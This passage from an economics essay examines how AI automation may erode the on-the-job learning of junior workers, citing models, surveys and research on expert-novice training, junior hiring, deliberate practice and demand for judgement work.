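|---|---|---|
| Novices each expert needs | 4 | 2 |
| Skills of the experts who take novices | 10 and 6 | 10, 6, 4 and 3 |
| Output now | 16 | 23 |
| Average skill of the next generation | 8 | 5.75 |

Output rises at once, because the best experts need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer need allow weaker experts to start work. But half of the novices now learn from those weaker experts. In Ide's full model, where a few experts are far better than the rest, the best methods spread more slowly and growth can slow permanently. The losses to later generations can outweigh the immediate gain.

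Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, and lenders won't accept knowledge as collateral because they can't repossess it. Novices can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable to those experts.

The effect reverses if AI also saves the best experts enough supervision time. In the example, an expert who runs three projects, each with two novices, teaches six people instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the loss better than this gain, but that evidence shows only that young people's employment has weakened in exposed occupations. There is only anecdotal evidence on whom they now work for, such as reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Employment counts alone couldn't reveal the problem, because all eight novices have jobs in both columns.

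In *Automation Learning and Career Dynamics*, Hurst and his co-authors find that some economies can settle into either of two lasting states, one where people learn a lot from their work and one where they learn little. Cheaper automation increases learning and welfare in the first state, but in the second it can tip the economy into a trap where skills stay low. The best policy in their model includes a tax on the profits from automation.

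Firms may also keep junior jobs but ask more of the people in them. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites research finding that junior software openings fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT, and that employers asked for more experience and better problem-solving in the junior jobs that remained. This favours newcomers who already have judgement over those who hoped to learn it on the job. AI may not be the whole cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that blaming AI is premature because the jobs most exposed to it also went remote.

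### Other ways to practise

Osmani proposes deliberate practice to make up for the lost repetition. He suggests that juniors build something substantial by hand, such as a parser (a program that works out the structure of text). He also tells them to write one sentence about every mistake an agent makes and look for patterns after 30 days, and to write a test of code quality, run it on 50 changes written by AI and study the results that surprise them. Juniors could learn faster from these exercises than from ordinary work, because fixing the same kind of bug for the hundredth time teaches very little. But Osmani doesn't compare people who have followed the programme with people who learned the old way.

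Firms could instead build the practice into the job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a career ladder for call centres that runs from voice agent to escalation specialist, quality evaluator, designer of AI conversations and operations supervisor. At each step people would learn by correcting the AI's work instead of handling routine calls. The proposal is untested, and the main uncertainty is whether firms would pay for such a ladder or hire fewer juniors.

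AI might also teach people directly. In a survey reported in WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*, most workers said they spent more time learning than before ChatGPT, especially those who saw AI as a useful way to build skills. But the survey relied on workers' own reports of their time and didn't measure whether they had learned anything, so it is weak evidence that AI tutoring can replace years of practice.

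The simulated workplaces that developers build for AI may be a better way to teach judgement. In the invented fund described earlier, a trainee could choose companies for a simulated quarter and immediately see what she had missed, including the failing subsidiary. Real analysts wait years for feedback that good and may never get it.

However, a simulation good enough to teach people to choose could also train a model to do it. People may still have an advantage because they can learn from far fewer attempts. A few hundred realistic cases might improve an analyst's judgement considerably, while DeepSeek's model trained on millions of scored attempts. That advantage would shrink if models learned more from each attempt.

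### Whether there is enough choosing to do

Even if newcomers learn to choose projects well, they need enough of that work to fill their days. Suppose ten analysts at a fund spend a tenth of their time deciding what to study, and AI takes over everything else. All ten stay fully employed only if the fund runs ten times as many projects or spends ten times as long choosing each one.

Longer searches bring diminishing gains. If the values of possible projects follow a bell curve and the analysts can rank them perfectly, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 extra evaluations but gains less than going from 10 to 100, which takes 90. A large investor might still find the longer search worthwhile, because a slightly better choice can be worth millions, but a small fund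 probably wouldn't.

Running more projects also has limits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software, so neither replaces the other well. If output depends equally on both at the start, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. Human effort is then the scarce input, which should be good for the pay of the people who supply it. But Demirer and colleagues found that across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total use did not increase, so extra projects may not create much lasting work for the people who choose them.

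History is more encouraging. Autor and Thompson estimate that abstract tasks, which include analysis and management, rose from 33% of American job tasks in 1977 to 54% in 2018, and that 77% of the tasks added over that period were abstract. Weighted by employment, the rise was smaller, from 37% to 49%. Much new thinking work therefore appeared as computers took over routine tasks. But the shift took four decades, and most abstract tasks involve carrying out an analysis or plan that someone else chose, which AI may now do too.

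A count of job titles can't show whether choosing is growing, because it is usually part of a larger job, so Freund and Mann had to ask a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each task. Time diaries from the same workers before and after their firms adopt agents would show whether the time saved goes into choosing. Researchers would also need to know how many of the extra projects anyone uses and what the people who choose them earn. If hours spent choosing and pay for it both rise, demand is growing faster than the supply of people who can do it. If hours rise while pay falls, people are probably crowding into choosing because AI has taken their other work.
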